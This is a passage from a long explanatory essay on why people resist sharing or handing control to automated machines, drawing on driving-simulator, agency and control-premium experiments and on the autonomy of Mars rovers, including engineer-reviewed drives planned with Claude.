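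In its strongest form, the feedback explanation is that a reluctant driver may have recognised that people are bad at supervising fast machines. She needn't be overestimating her own skill or worrying about a lawsuit. On this view, she could sensibly prefer either driving by herself or letting the car do everything to sharing control with it.

### Designs that keep the driver in the loop

If the problem comes from the driver's place in the control loop, sharing control differently should reduce it. In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver also holds it. She feels which way the system is steering and can follow it or overrule it by pushing harder. Because she keeps steering throughout, she never has to take over suddenly.

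*Sharing Control Between Humans and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (Griffiths and Gillespie, 2005) tested such a wheel in a driving simulator. With the assistance, drivers followed the lane at least 30% more accurately and needed 29% less visual attention. The reduced need for attention matters as much as the improved accuracy, because a supervising driver usually has to give the road her full attention for little benefit.

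The horse-and-rider model, or H-metaphor, applies the same idea to the whole vehicle. Flemisch and colleagues set it out for NASA in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003). A rider can hold the reins tightly and direct each step, or loosen them and let the horse choose its path. She can feel through the reins and saddle what the horse is about to do, and it won't run into a tree just because she stops paying attention. A car built on this model would let its driver shift between tight and loose control without a formal handover, and she would feel through the controls what it was about to do. The model is a guideline for designers, and work based on it has mostly used simulators and prototypes, so it provides little evidence about what the public would accept.

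Haptic guidance can also create dependence. *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) compared continuous guidance with guidance that acted only when the driver had strayed too far. Continuous guidance produced better lane-keeping, but drivers had more trouble when it suddenly switched off, so holding the wheel had not fully preserved their skill.

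The method also depends on almost immediate feedback. According to Sheridan, when an operator feels delayed forces through the control she steers with, the results of her earlier movements push her, and the system becomes unstable. Waiting between movements avoids this. So physically sharing control suits the car but would fail with a rover on Mars. The slow supervision used for the rover would fail in the car.

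If the feedback explanation is right, people dislike being unable to see and correct what the machine is doing, so they should prefer haptic shared control to a system that steers silently until it fails. They should dislike haptic shared control most of all if their objection is to sharing control as such, because the machine pulls on the wheel while they hold it. The experiments above measured how well people drove, so they don't settle which arrangement people would choose.

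### The feeling of being in control

A person's place in the control loop may affect how she feels as well as how she drives. The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt. Some psychologists also use a less direct measure called intentional binding. When someone presses a key and hears a tone a moment later, she tends to perceive the two events as closer together than they were. In the original experiments, this effect disappeared when the movement was involuntary. Many psychologists therefore take a shorter perceived interval as a sign that the person felt responsible for the tone.

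Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied both measures to a simulated autopilot. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched an aircraft follow its route and dealt with other aircraft that got in its way. At every level of automation, the computer detected the conflict. At the lowest level, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second, the computer chose the heading. At the third, the computer also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest, the participant only watched.

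A message reporting whether the conflict was resolved appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the new heading was engaged, and the participant estimated the interval. After each block of nine trials, she also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly she felt she had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, the estimated intervals grew longer and the ratings of agency fell. The two measures had a strong negative correlation, averaging −0.84 across the four levels.

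The feedback was equally fast at all four levels, so slow feedback can't have caused the fall in agency. The levels differed in how much of the work the participant did before the button press. The experiment therefore supports the part of the feedback explanation that concerns a person's place in the loop, but not the part that concerns speed. Someone who only pressed the button felt less like the cause than someone who had chosen the heading, but more so than someone who only watched. Tapping "buy" on a detergent chosen by a shopping agent may feel similar to only pressing the button.

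There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Automation had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest interval of 750 milliseconds, even though earlier experiments had found binding at much shorter ones. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding happens within a time window that varies with the task, which is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. At the highest level of automation, participants hadn't pressed anything, so they judged the interval between a light and a sound, a slightly different pair of events than at the other levels. Each participant also gave only one rating of agency per level. Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each a different rating, even if they feel the same in all of them.

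Binding may not measure agency. Wen and colleagues call it very noisy because researchers need many trials to find a difference, and they report that studies disagree about whether it matches people's own reports of control. Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, found that people also perceived the interval as shorter when a machine caused the effect, which suggests that binding reflects a belief about causes in general. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*. They found about as much binding when people kept their hands still and watched a virtual hand press a button as when people pressed it themselves. The aircraft participants' own ratings are therefore better evidence of lost agency than their time estimates.

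Pressing a button to avoid another aircraft is also very different from steering, where a person acts and gets feedback continuously. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) studied continuous control in *Influence of Levels of Automation on the Sense of Agency During Continuous Action*. Participants' sense of agency held up or even increased with a good deal of assistance, but fell sharply when the computer was doing almost everything.

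This makes sense if people judge their control partly by whether they get what they want. Wen and colleagues report that people feel strong agency when they achieve their goal, even if the machine's movements don't quite match their own. They think the most important thing in a car is that it moves as the driver intends. A driver can feel more in control with power steering than without it. So sharing control with a machine needn't make someone feel less in control, though it does when the machine acts against her intentions or leaves her with nothing to do.

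If intentions matter, a machine might help by showing what it is about to do. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tried this in *Agency Modulates Interactions with Automation Technologies* (2018). When an automated system displayed its next action, people felt more in control of it and found it more acceptable. They could not steer it any more than before, but they could compare what happened with what they had expected.

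The content of the message matters too. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues had people drive a simulated car that braked automatically. Drivers preferred a message giving the reason for braking, such as an obstacle ahead, to one announcing only that the car was braking. They drove worse with only the announcement. Those who received both messages drove most safely but also had more negative feelings. More information about a fast machine can help people supervise it but also make them more anxious about it.

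### A cause of resistance, or an accompaniment?

Most of this research measures how well people control machines, and some measures how they feel while doing so, but hardly any measures whether they refuse. Sheridan and Ferrell's operators weren't given the choice of not picking up the block, and the drivers in takeover experiments had already agreed to take part. The research shows that people have good reason to resist sharing control of a fast machine, but it doesn't show that this is why they resist.

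The experiment on displaying the machine's intentions comes closest to showing that feedback causes acceptance, because the researchers changed what the system displayed and acceptance changed as a result. But displaying what the machine is about to do also shows that it has interpreted the situation correctly, so people may have accepted it because they thought it was more competent. People who find a system acceptable in a laboratory may also still be unwilling to let it drive their children to school.

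A weak sense of agency can't be enough to cause resistance. Someone asleep on a train has no part in the feedback loop and no feeling of control, but this doesn't usually trouble her. The feedback explanation can account for this case because nobody expects her to correct the driver. The duty to step in is then the important factor, and the feeling of agency may only accompany it. When a machine takes over most of a task, people feel less in control and also become worse at correcting the machine, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

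The strong sales of supervised automation are a more serious difficulty, since the explanation counts most clearly against this arrangement. If buyers don't know about the risk, the speed of the loop can't explain their choices, because people can respond only to a shortage of time that they're aware of. Many may become aware of it the first time the car does something alarming. If the explanation is right, owners should then become more reluctant after a close call, even if the car's overall record stays excellent.

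A direct test would be to offer people the same car with the same crash record and insurance, and vary only how many seconds of warning they got before they had to take over. If they would pay much more for thirty seconds than for three, the time available to correct an error would be influencing their choice. If they would pay the same for both, the difficulty of supervising a fast machine would explain little of the public's reluctance, though it would remain a serious safety problem.

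## The explanation that control is valued for its own sake

According to this explanation, many people would refuse to let a machine take over even if it removed the risk of a crash, the blame for one, and the chance of a moment of desperation at the wheel, because they want to make the decision themselves. Under the rival performance, responsibility and feedback explanations, people want control in order to avoid these problems, so they should be happy to let such a machine take over.

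Someone eating at her favourite restaurant may want to order for herself, even if the waiter could guess what she would enjoy most. Nobody will blame her for a dull dinner, and she is in no hurry. She seems to accept a slightly worse meal so that she can choose it herself.

A diner who chooses her own meal instead of letting the waiter choose may think she knows her taste better than he does, in which case the performance explanation accounts for her choice. To show that people value control itself, an experimenter has to find out how much they think control improves their chances, then see whether they pay more for it than that improvement is worth.

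### Paying to keep a decision

Economists have found two ways to do this. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a game in which a principal could make a decision herself or hand it to an agent. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal had to state the minimum effort the agent would have to put in for her to let him decide.

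At exactly that level of effort, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away. Each option was a gamble with known odds and prizes. The researchers later offered her the same gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision to keep or give away, and measured the guaranteed amount of money she considered equal in value to each. Someone who cared only about money would have valued the two lotteries equally.

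Most principals valued the lottery based on delegating more highly than the one based on keeping the decision, by about 17% on average. For example, a principal might value the delegation lottery at $11.70 and the other at $10. She had treated them as equal in the game, so making the decision herself must have been worth $1.70 to her. Overconfidence is an unlikely cause, because success depended on effort and luck rather than skill.

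Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, dealt with overconfidence by measuring it. Participants briefly previewed questions from two logic quizzes, one they would take and one a partner would take. For each question, they estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would get it right, and they could earn money for accurate estimates. They then repeatedly chose between two bets. One paid $20 if the participant answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different one correctly. Since the prize was the same, a participant who wanted the most money only had to pick the bet she had rated more likely to win.

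By their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves, which Owens and colleagues call the control premium.

People vary widely around this average. In Owens, Grossman and Fackler's 2012 draft, where the overall gap was smaller, 69 participants chose consistently. By a cautious count, 45 of them would pay nothing for control, 18 would pay about $3 on average, and six would pay to avoid it. By a looser count, which estimates each person's price from the choices on either side of it, 45 of 68 would pay for control. Almost everyone picked the better bet when the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points. People who like control therefore seem willing to pay only a small amount for it.

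Participants may have avoided betting on their partners because they knew so little about them. To check this, the researchers told some participants their partner's score on a practice quiz and how often other people had answered the question correctly. In this group, the gap between actual and predicted choices fell to 0.4 percentage points. But a few people who kept betting against themselves had pulled that figure down, and the average person's estimated premium was higher than in the other groups. The researchers conclude that the premium doesn't depend on uncertainty about the partner, but a group of 26 people is too small to settle the question.

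These results also may not apply to machines, because the alternative in both experiments was to rely on another person. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) in which people preferred that others not affect their earnings. Someone who dislikes depending on other people might not mind depending on a shopping agent.

### A small say over an algorithm

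In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They could earn a bonus for accuracy using either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. Everyone learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how far people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

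| Study | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% |
| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| 2. Online, 816 people | None | 47% |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

People were much more willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts, but the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. This is hard to explain if they wanted to correct the model's errors. In the second study, the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, which would earn a participant a bonus of 20 cents. If she adjusted every forecast by 10 percentiles in the right direction, she could at best reduce the error to 7.5 and double her bonus. With adjustments of 2 percentiles,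 she could at best reduce it to 15.5, which still earned 20 cents. She might gain a little from the smaller adjustments if the model did better or worse than usual on her students, but far less than she could gain from the larger ones. Participants also chose before they had seen how accurate any forecast was, so they weren't responding to errors they had observed.

Participants also adjusted the forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not necessarily more of it.

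The desire for control isn't specific to machines. In a further study with about 2,000 participants, permission to adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. With or without that permission, a larger share chose the algorithm than the other person, so participants weren't avoiding machines in particular.

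A defender of the feedback explanation has several answers. Participants who chose an adjustable model expected to see each forecast and be able to adjust it if it looked wrong, which is a form of checking even if the correction was too small to help much. Few people would work out how much 2 percentiles were worth before making a choice worth a few cents. Because the task had no deadline and put nobody in danger, it can't show how people feel about having only a second to prevent a crash.

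The third study gives this defender some support. Participants first had to use the model for ten forecasts, with or without the power to adjust them, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who could adjust the first ten, 30% chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged for the next ten, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. People who valued control for its own sake should have kept it. Perhaps they learned from working with the forecasts that the model was good. But those who couldn't adjust the forecasts hadn't made any of their own either, so they hadn't seen how large their own errors were, which could also explain the difference.

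Charness and Gneezy compared the demand for control with the demand for feedback in *Portfolio Choice and Risk Attitudes* (2010). Participants put money into a risky investment whose outcome depended on a die. They preferred to roll the die themselves when this was free, but not when they had to pay a small sum. They were willing to pay for more frequent results and more chances to change their investment. This suggests that they valued feedback more than control for its own sake, although a chance to change an investment is also a kind of control.

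### The illusion of control

Rolling the die can't improve the odds, but some people may feel that it does. Langer named this feeling in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). In her best-known experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When an experimenter later asked for their selling price, those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Langer argues that choosing, competing and practising are features of games of skill, so people who do them in a game of chance behave as if skill could help.

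Owens and colleagues point out that an illusion of control is a mistaken belief, whereas a control premium is a preference. Someone who wrongly thinks her own ticket is more likely to win might change her mind if she understood the odds, but better information would not change the choice of someone who knows the odds are equal and still prefers to choose. We can't tell from Langer's asking prices which kind of person the office workers were, because she didn't separately measure how likely they thought they were to win.

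In *It Won't Happen to Me* (1993), McKenna asked people to compare their own chance of a car accident with the average person's. They thought they were less likely than average to have an accident as a driver, but not as a passenger. A driver who feels safer at the wheel because of this overconfidence fits the performance explanation. Some of what looks like love of control in driving is therefore probably overconfidence, though the bets in the quiz experiment suggest that the rest is not.

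### Risks people choose

Drivers also risk injury or death, whereas participants in these experiments could lose only a few dollars. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Starr used American accident records to infer how much danger the public had accepted in return for the benefits of various activities. The public appeared willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. If giving up the wheel turned a voluntary risk into an involuntary one, a driverless car might have to be 1,000 times as safe as a human driver.

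Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found that the data couldn't support such a figure. Starr's curve for involuntary risks was based on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had not estimated a benefit for natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. Starr had suggested that acceptable risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves without natural hazards, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power and voluntary risk with the power of 1.8. The new curves cross, so the ratio between the two kinds of risk depends on the size of the benefit and equals one where they cross.

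The positions of the other points were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave only about $100. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk were important to whether people accepted it, but they called any numerical ratio speculative. Later research asked people about risks directly, and Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that familiarity, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also seemed to matter. Differences in these may explain part of Starr's gap.

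Starr's data would be a poor guide to driverless cars even if his ratio were right. He counted motor vehicles as an involuntary risk, although drivers have more control than almost anyone else exposed to such a risk. Choosing a risk is also different from controlling it. A robotaxi passenger chooses the ride but doesn't control the steering, while a pedestrian in front of the car didn't choose the ride and doesn't control the steering either. If people object mainly to imposed risks, the pedestrian has more reason to object than the passenger. The Chinese survey by Liu and colleagues is a better guide to the safety margin people require, and it found a margin far smaller than Starr's.

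### Driving and chores

The value of control can be added to the rule for delegating. Let *k* be what a person would pay to keep the decision for herself. With the other symbols as before, she should delegate when

*mL* + *c* + *k* < *hL* + *w*.

In the earlier example, a shopper who used an agent and glanced at the basket saved $4.55 an order. If *k* is a fixed sum of about a dollar, roughly the average in the quiz experiment, she should still use the agent. If *k* is 8% to 15% of the order's value, it comes to between $4.80 and $9 on a $60 order, and she should choose her own groceries. The quiz experiment can't show whether *k* is fixed or proportional because every prize was $20.

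Her glance at the basket may also reduce *k*. If a small say is nearly as satisfying as a large one, approving the order could give her most of what she wants from control while the software does the work. This would help explain why people in the shopping surveys were much more willing to let an agent choose a product if they approved the payment, even for routine purchases such as detergent.

Many people enjoy driving, and far fewer enjoy buying detergent. This affects *w*, the effort of the task, rather than *k*. Someone who likes to drive may consider the time well spent, or even pay to drive more. For her, *w* is negative, and a machine that drives for her removes something she enjoys. Consistent with this, Wheeler and colleagues found a small association in their survey between worry about a less fulfilling life and wanting less automation.

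If people keep control because they enjoy driving, they should be more willing to give it up on trips they don't enjoy, which the three main explanations don't predict. Suppose a woman drives to work through heavy traffic on Monday and along the coast for fun on Sunday. A robotaxi would have the same crash record on both days, the same company would answer for its errors, and she would have no duty to intervene on either trip. If she would gladly use it on Monday but not on Sunday, safety, blame and the speed of feedback can't explain the difference. Pew and YouGov asked about riding in a driverless car in general, so their surveys can't show how many people would make the same choice.

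People who mainly value control for its own sake should prefer supervised automation to a robotaxi, because the driver can overrule the system at any time. People who dread having to correct a fast machine should prefer the robotaxi. Supervised automation sells strongly, as would be expected if buyers like to keep some control.

### Trains, lifts and aircraft

People ride trains, lifts and aircraft every day without controlling them. Once the doors close, an airline passenger has no influence over the flight and can't get out. If people disliked giving up control as much as some accounts of driverless cars suggest, far fewer would fly.

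One reply is that airline passengers have no control to give up, because hardly anyone can fly an airliner. They can only choose between being flown and not flying, whereas participants in the quiz experiment could always bet on themselves. This reply works less well for lifts, because most people going to the tenth floor take one, even though anyone fit enough could climb the stairs and keep full control of their movement.

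A better reply is that people do value control for its own sake, but only a little. Flying from London to Rome takes about two and a half hours, and driving takes about eighteen. Someone who would give up even 15% of the value of a trip to stay in control would still fly. The same person might take the stairs for one floor, because the lift saves her so little. On this view, people would resist a machine only when it is just slightly better than what they could do themselves. A driverless car may seem that way to someone who thinks she drives well and doesn't mind driving.

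Small amounts of control may also make people more willing to use a machine. Lift passengers choose the floor and can usually press a button to open the doors or raise the alarm. If people are as easily satisfied as they were in the forecasting experiments, a robotaxi company could persuade many reluctant passengers to ride by letting them change the route or ask for a gentler ride, even if this made little difference to how the car drove.

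Ordinary car journeys are a harder case for the control explanation. People who can drive often ride as passengers while a friend or spouse drives, on the same roads and at the same speed. The driver may be no better than they are, and being driven may save them only effort. A passenger can ask her friend to slow down, but she would have more control if she drove. If her desire for control isn't strong enough to make her insist on driving, it probably isn't the main reason she would refuse a robotaxi.

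## The objection that remote machines are not left alone

The explanations so far all assume that people leave a Mars rover to find its own way. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT and a qualified pilot, challenges that assumption in his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) summarises his argument that, although engineers have promised fully automated spacecraft, submersibles and aircraft for decades, the most advanced of these vehicles still have a driver or pilot somewhere in the network.

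One of Mindell's examples is submersibles, which engineers expected to end up exploring the sea floor unattended. Submersibles work better with even a little contact with the people monitoring them, so better communications made full automation less useful. Apollo astronauts handled the Moon landings with a computer that gave them more control, though the missions' planners had expected them to be little more than passengers. Mindell says this computer produced a less automated spacecraft, "closer to the perfect 5" on Sheridan's ten-level scale. Airline pilots still constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, even though airliners can land themselves in some circumstances.

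If he is right, the rover's operators and the driver of a car with supervised automation are both supervisors who differ mainly in how long they have to act. The contrast to explain would then be between slow and fast supervision rather than between delegation and control.

### From a 1964 memo to rovers that steer themselves

Engineers were planning to divide the work between Mars and Earth before any spacecraft had landed there. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took up a proposal for a 5,000-pound lander that would spend a year looking for life. In *Computer Control of a Machine for Exploring Mars* (1964), he argued that the lander should be able to move and that a programmable computer should run it. The response delay varied from just over six minutes to almost 25, which was too long for anyone to steer it from Earth, so programs on board would have to steer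 it past obstacles. He was prepared to accept "very slow progress" of 10 to 100 centimetres a second, which is still faster than the average of less than 3 centimetres a second for Perseverance, the rover NASA landed in 2021.

McCarthy still expected the machine to need people, and his plan relied heavily on reprogramming it from Earth when something unexpected happened. He doubted that by 1970 anyone could write a program that could identify what was interesting, recognise any form of life or cope with any terrain. Rover teams still divide the work roughly this way, with the rover doing the steering and people on Earth making most of the judgements.

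The two Viking orbiters became autonomous only late in their mission. Hutchings (1983) explains in *The Autonomous Viking* that NASA launched the Viking spacecraft in 1975 and planned to finish the project in 1978, but extended it to 1980 because they were working so well. During the extension, delays in controlling the orbiters from Earth grew, and over two years the ground crew gradually made the orbiters autonomous, which kept them working longer. Mindell could point out that people made all of these changes, but they made them so that the orbiters would need less human control.

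In May 1999, NASA tested a more ambitious kind of delegation on its Deep Space 1 probe. According to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), software called Remote Agent took primary command of the probe for a planned 48 hours. Engineers gave the software broad goals, such as finding the probe's position and firing the engine when practical, and it worked out the detailed activities. The engineers watched throughout and simulated faults to see whether the software could recover. If it met a problem too serious for it to fix, it would wait for help from Earth.

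Early Mars rovers could steer themselves only a short distance at a time. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) explains that Sojourner, which landed in 1997, had to stop every 13 centimetres while its computer assessed the ground. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could go up to half a metre between stops. Perseverance has faster cameras and an extra computer for processing images, so it can usually work out its path while moving.

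### A rover's working day

Scientists choose Perseverance's destinations, and engineers at JPL plan how to reach them. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of up to 60 engineers who look after the rover's driving, robotic arm and sampling equipment. The team's rover planners study pictures and terrain data, then set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions.

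The planners also mark keep-out zones for the rover. NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive* explains that AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system, is very good at detecting large rocks and steep slopes but doesn't detect sand. AutoNav judges the ground by shape, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that shape alone doesn't show how much the wheels will slip or the soil will give way.

After the planners have checked and sent the commands, AutoNav chooses the path between waypoints. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), the software uses the rover's pictures to assess about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover. It ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness, then runs a slower collision check on the few at the top. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020)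 explains that this check must test many rover positions along each path. The check takes longest on difficult ground, where more of the paths fail.

If the software can't find a safe path quickly, the Perseverance rover stops while the computer keeps looking. If the wheels slip too much or the rover loses track of its movement, the drive ends and the rover waits for new instructions. The cold keeps it from driving at night. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) adds that the team parks it by mid-afternoon if it is heading towards the Sun, because glare interferes with its cameras.

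The longer the rover drives, the less certain its position becomes. The software enlarges the keep-out zones to compensate, which can narrow a safe corridor by tens of metres. Engineers used to remove the uncertainty by locating the rover precisely before each new plan. In February 2026, Perseverance located itself by matching its pictures to an orbital map that engineers had sent in December. It needed three attempts because of faulty memory, but Maimone and colleagues expect the method to allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan.

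Autonomy also gives the team time off. Near the end of its first year on Mars, Perseverance drove 509.75 metres over three Martian days on instructions that the team had prepared in one day on Earth. NASA uses such multi-day plans mainly for weekends and holidays.

### What "90% autonomous" means

According to IEEE Spectrum, Perseverance had done about 90% of its driving autonomously by 28 October 2024, compared with about 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. The 90% figure comes from *Enhanced Autonomous Navigation on the Perseverance Mars Rover*, by Toupet, Ono and colleagues. IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars* quotes them as saying that about 90% of 32.1 kilometres of driving "has used ENav to evaluate the terrain". ENav is Perseverance's version of the navigation software.

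Evaluating the terrain isn't necessarily the same as choosing the path. Maimone and colleagues break down the driving up to 11 December 2025 in more detail.

| How the rover drove | Distance | Share of all driving |
|---|---|---|
| It chose its own way round obstacles and keep-out zones | 31.9 km | 75% |
| It checked the terrain and would stop at an obstacle | 0.3 km | 0.6% |
| It followed the path sent from Earth | 9.9 km | 23% |

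Maimone and colleagues also say that over 90% of the driving was autonomous. That figure probably includes some drives in which the rover analysed the terrain but followed a path sent from Earth. The share is about three quarters if it includes only driving in which the rover could choose its own path. That is still far more than the roughly 5% that Universe Today reports for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

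Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) reported that the rover's longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres. The single-day record at the time was 347.7 metres, so the longer drive must have taken more than two days. At the rover's average speed when it chooses its own path, it would have been moving for about seven and a half hours.

Perseverance has since broken the single-day record. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) reports that the rover covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes on 19 June 2025. It chose its own route for 98% of that distance. By 11 October 2026, it had driven 45.22 kilometres in total, just past the record that Opportunity took almost 15 years to set.

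The comparison with Curiosity partly reflects a difference in the rovers' wheels. In JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*, a mission engineer explains that small, sharp rocks were making holes in Curiosity's wheels and that its version of AutoNav didn't avoid them. The team therefore stopped relying on it. People took back a task that the machine was doing badly, as the performance explanation predicts.

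The rise in self-driving from Opportunity to Perseverance is also good evidence for that explanation. The rovers had become much better at driving themselves. The radio delay stayed in the same range, and the same laboratory answered for the rovers' mistakes, so neither slower feedback nor a change in responsibility can account for the rise. Better software may not explain all of it, though, because Perseverance's mission also called for long drives between sampling sites, which gave the team more reason to use AutoNav.

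### When the rover needs its team

The strongest evidence against Mindell is Perseverance's crossing of a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in the summer of 2023. The planned route was 520 metres, but the rover drove 759. According to JPL, much of the extra distance came from AutoNav steering round rocks that weren't visible in the orbital pictures used to plan the route, so the planners couldn't have drawn that path in advance. The crossing took six days of autonomous driving, and JPL's deputy lead planner estimated that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more days.

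Mindell could reply that the rover coped with Snowdrift Peak because its problems there were mostly rocks. For two months in the spring of 2024, AutoNav could not drive at all, because the ground was too rocky or steeper than the team's 16-degree limit. The engineers formed a group that tested changes in simulation, raised some of the limits and rewrote parts of the software.

Perseverance also needed help to climb out of Jezero Crater, where it had landed. On one hill, it slipped so much that its drives kept ending early. Planners noticed rocks poking through the soil on the northern side, guessed that the ground there would be firmer, and drove the rover there across the slope and in reverse. Later, it reached ground so featureless that the software couldn't measure the rover's movement by comparing pictures. The planners replaced the usual safeguard, which would have ended the drive, with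 a looser one that required a successful measurement only every 20 metres. They knew the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned for that distance without moving it forward.

These cases support Mindell's view that remote machines depend on people, as does the twelve-day halt in rover operations in January 2025, when wildfires closed JPL to all but emergency staff. But in each case, the team had days or weeks to find a solution. Nobody had to take direct control, and trying would have been useless with a signal delay of several minutes.

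### Drives planned by a language model

In December 2025, the team also delegated part of the planning. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped plan. Claude analysed high-resolution orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

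According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the programming language that rover planners use.

The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted position, before sending anything to Mars. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. They divided it more finely where it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because pictures taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly. Sand is the hazard that AutoNav doesn't detect. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

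JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" fairly describes the first draft but not the plan that went to Mars. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the planning was at about level 5, since the computer proposed a route and people had to approve it. The driving between waypoints was much more automated.

According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and two successful drives can't show how often the model would produce a dangerous plan. If the estimate is right, though, checking a route takes much less effort than drawing one, so drawing routes is a good task to delegate. The engineers can also do all their checking before the rover moves.

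### Why space engineers keep people involved

Human involvement in a space mission doesn't prove that the machine needs it. In *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams report on interviews from November 2023 in which they asked five space-robotics professionals how they decide what to automate. They published a first account of the interviews in *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (2024).

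Some of the reasons were technical. One interviewee described a mission where everything had to be automatic because the delay was an hour or more and operations lasted only a few minutes. On other missions, the onboard computers were too weak for complex decisions, so people had to make them. Cost mattered too. The same interviewee complained that autonomy can mean "spending $100 to save a nickel" and called humans the cheapest computers available.

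The interviewees also thought that operators' sense of control affected these decisions. One said that people in the industry are used to having humans involved and "wanna feel like they can take that control back", even when this adds nothing to safety. One company let people abort its system's operations to increase their trust in it, although an abort at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. Another interviewee had given astronauts an unnecessary role so that they would feel involved in the mission.

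Performance doesn't easily explain the abort option, because the option could make the outcome worse. Customers and operators may have wanted it because they valued control for its own sake, as in the experiments on adjustable forecasts, where even a very small say made people more willing to use an algorithm. Or they may have wrongly believed that the option made them safer. Five interviews can't establish how common either motive is. Most of the interviewees were managers or executives and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, so much of what they said about operators' feelings was second-hand.

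If the interviewees are right, some of the people in the networks Mindell describes are there because others feel better with a human involved. That would weaken his argument that advanced machines still have operators because full autonomy works badly. It would also mean that even specialists whose machines are millions of kilometres from anyone the machines could hurt may be reluctant to give up control completely.

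### Delegation between checks

Mindell's evidence is strong against the idea of a machine that works without people, but much weaker against delegation. A person who delegates can still set limits, such as waypoints, keep-out zones or a price cap on detergent. A team that plans a rover's next drive and repairs its software has still delegated the steering if the rover chooses its own way round the rocks.

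His claim could also become too broad. If setting a goal or fixing a fault is enough to make someone part of a machine's control, then a dishwasher isn't autonomous either, because its owner loads it and calls the repairman. It is more useful to ask when people have to be involved. Perseverance's operators are involved before and after a drive, but they can't supervise its turns as it makes them, because the rover has usually passed a rock by the time they see a picture of it.

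The rover also spends little of its time driving. The driving times that Maimone and colleagues list add up to about 470 hours over 1,710 Martian days, or a little over 15 minutes a day. The rover's team has the rest of the day to study the results and decide what to do next.

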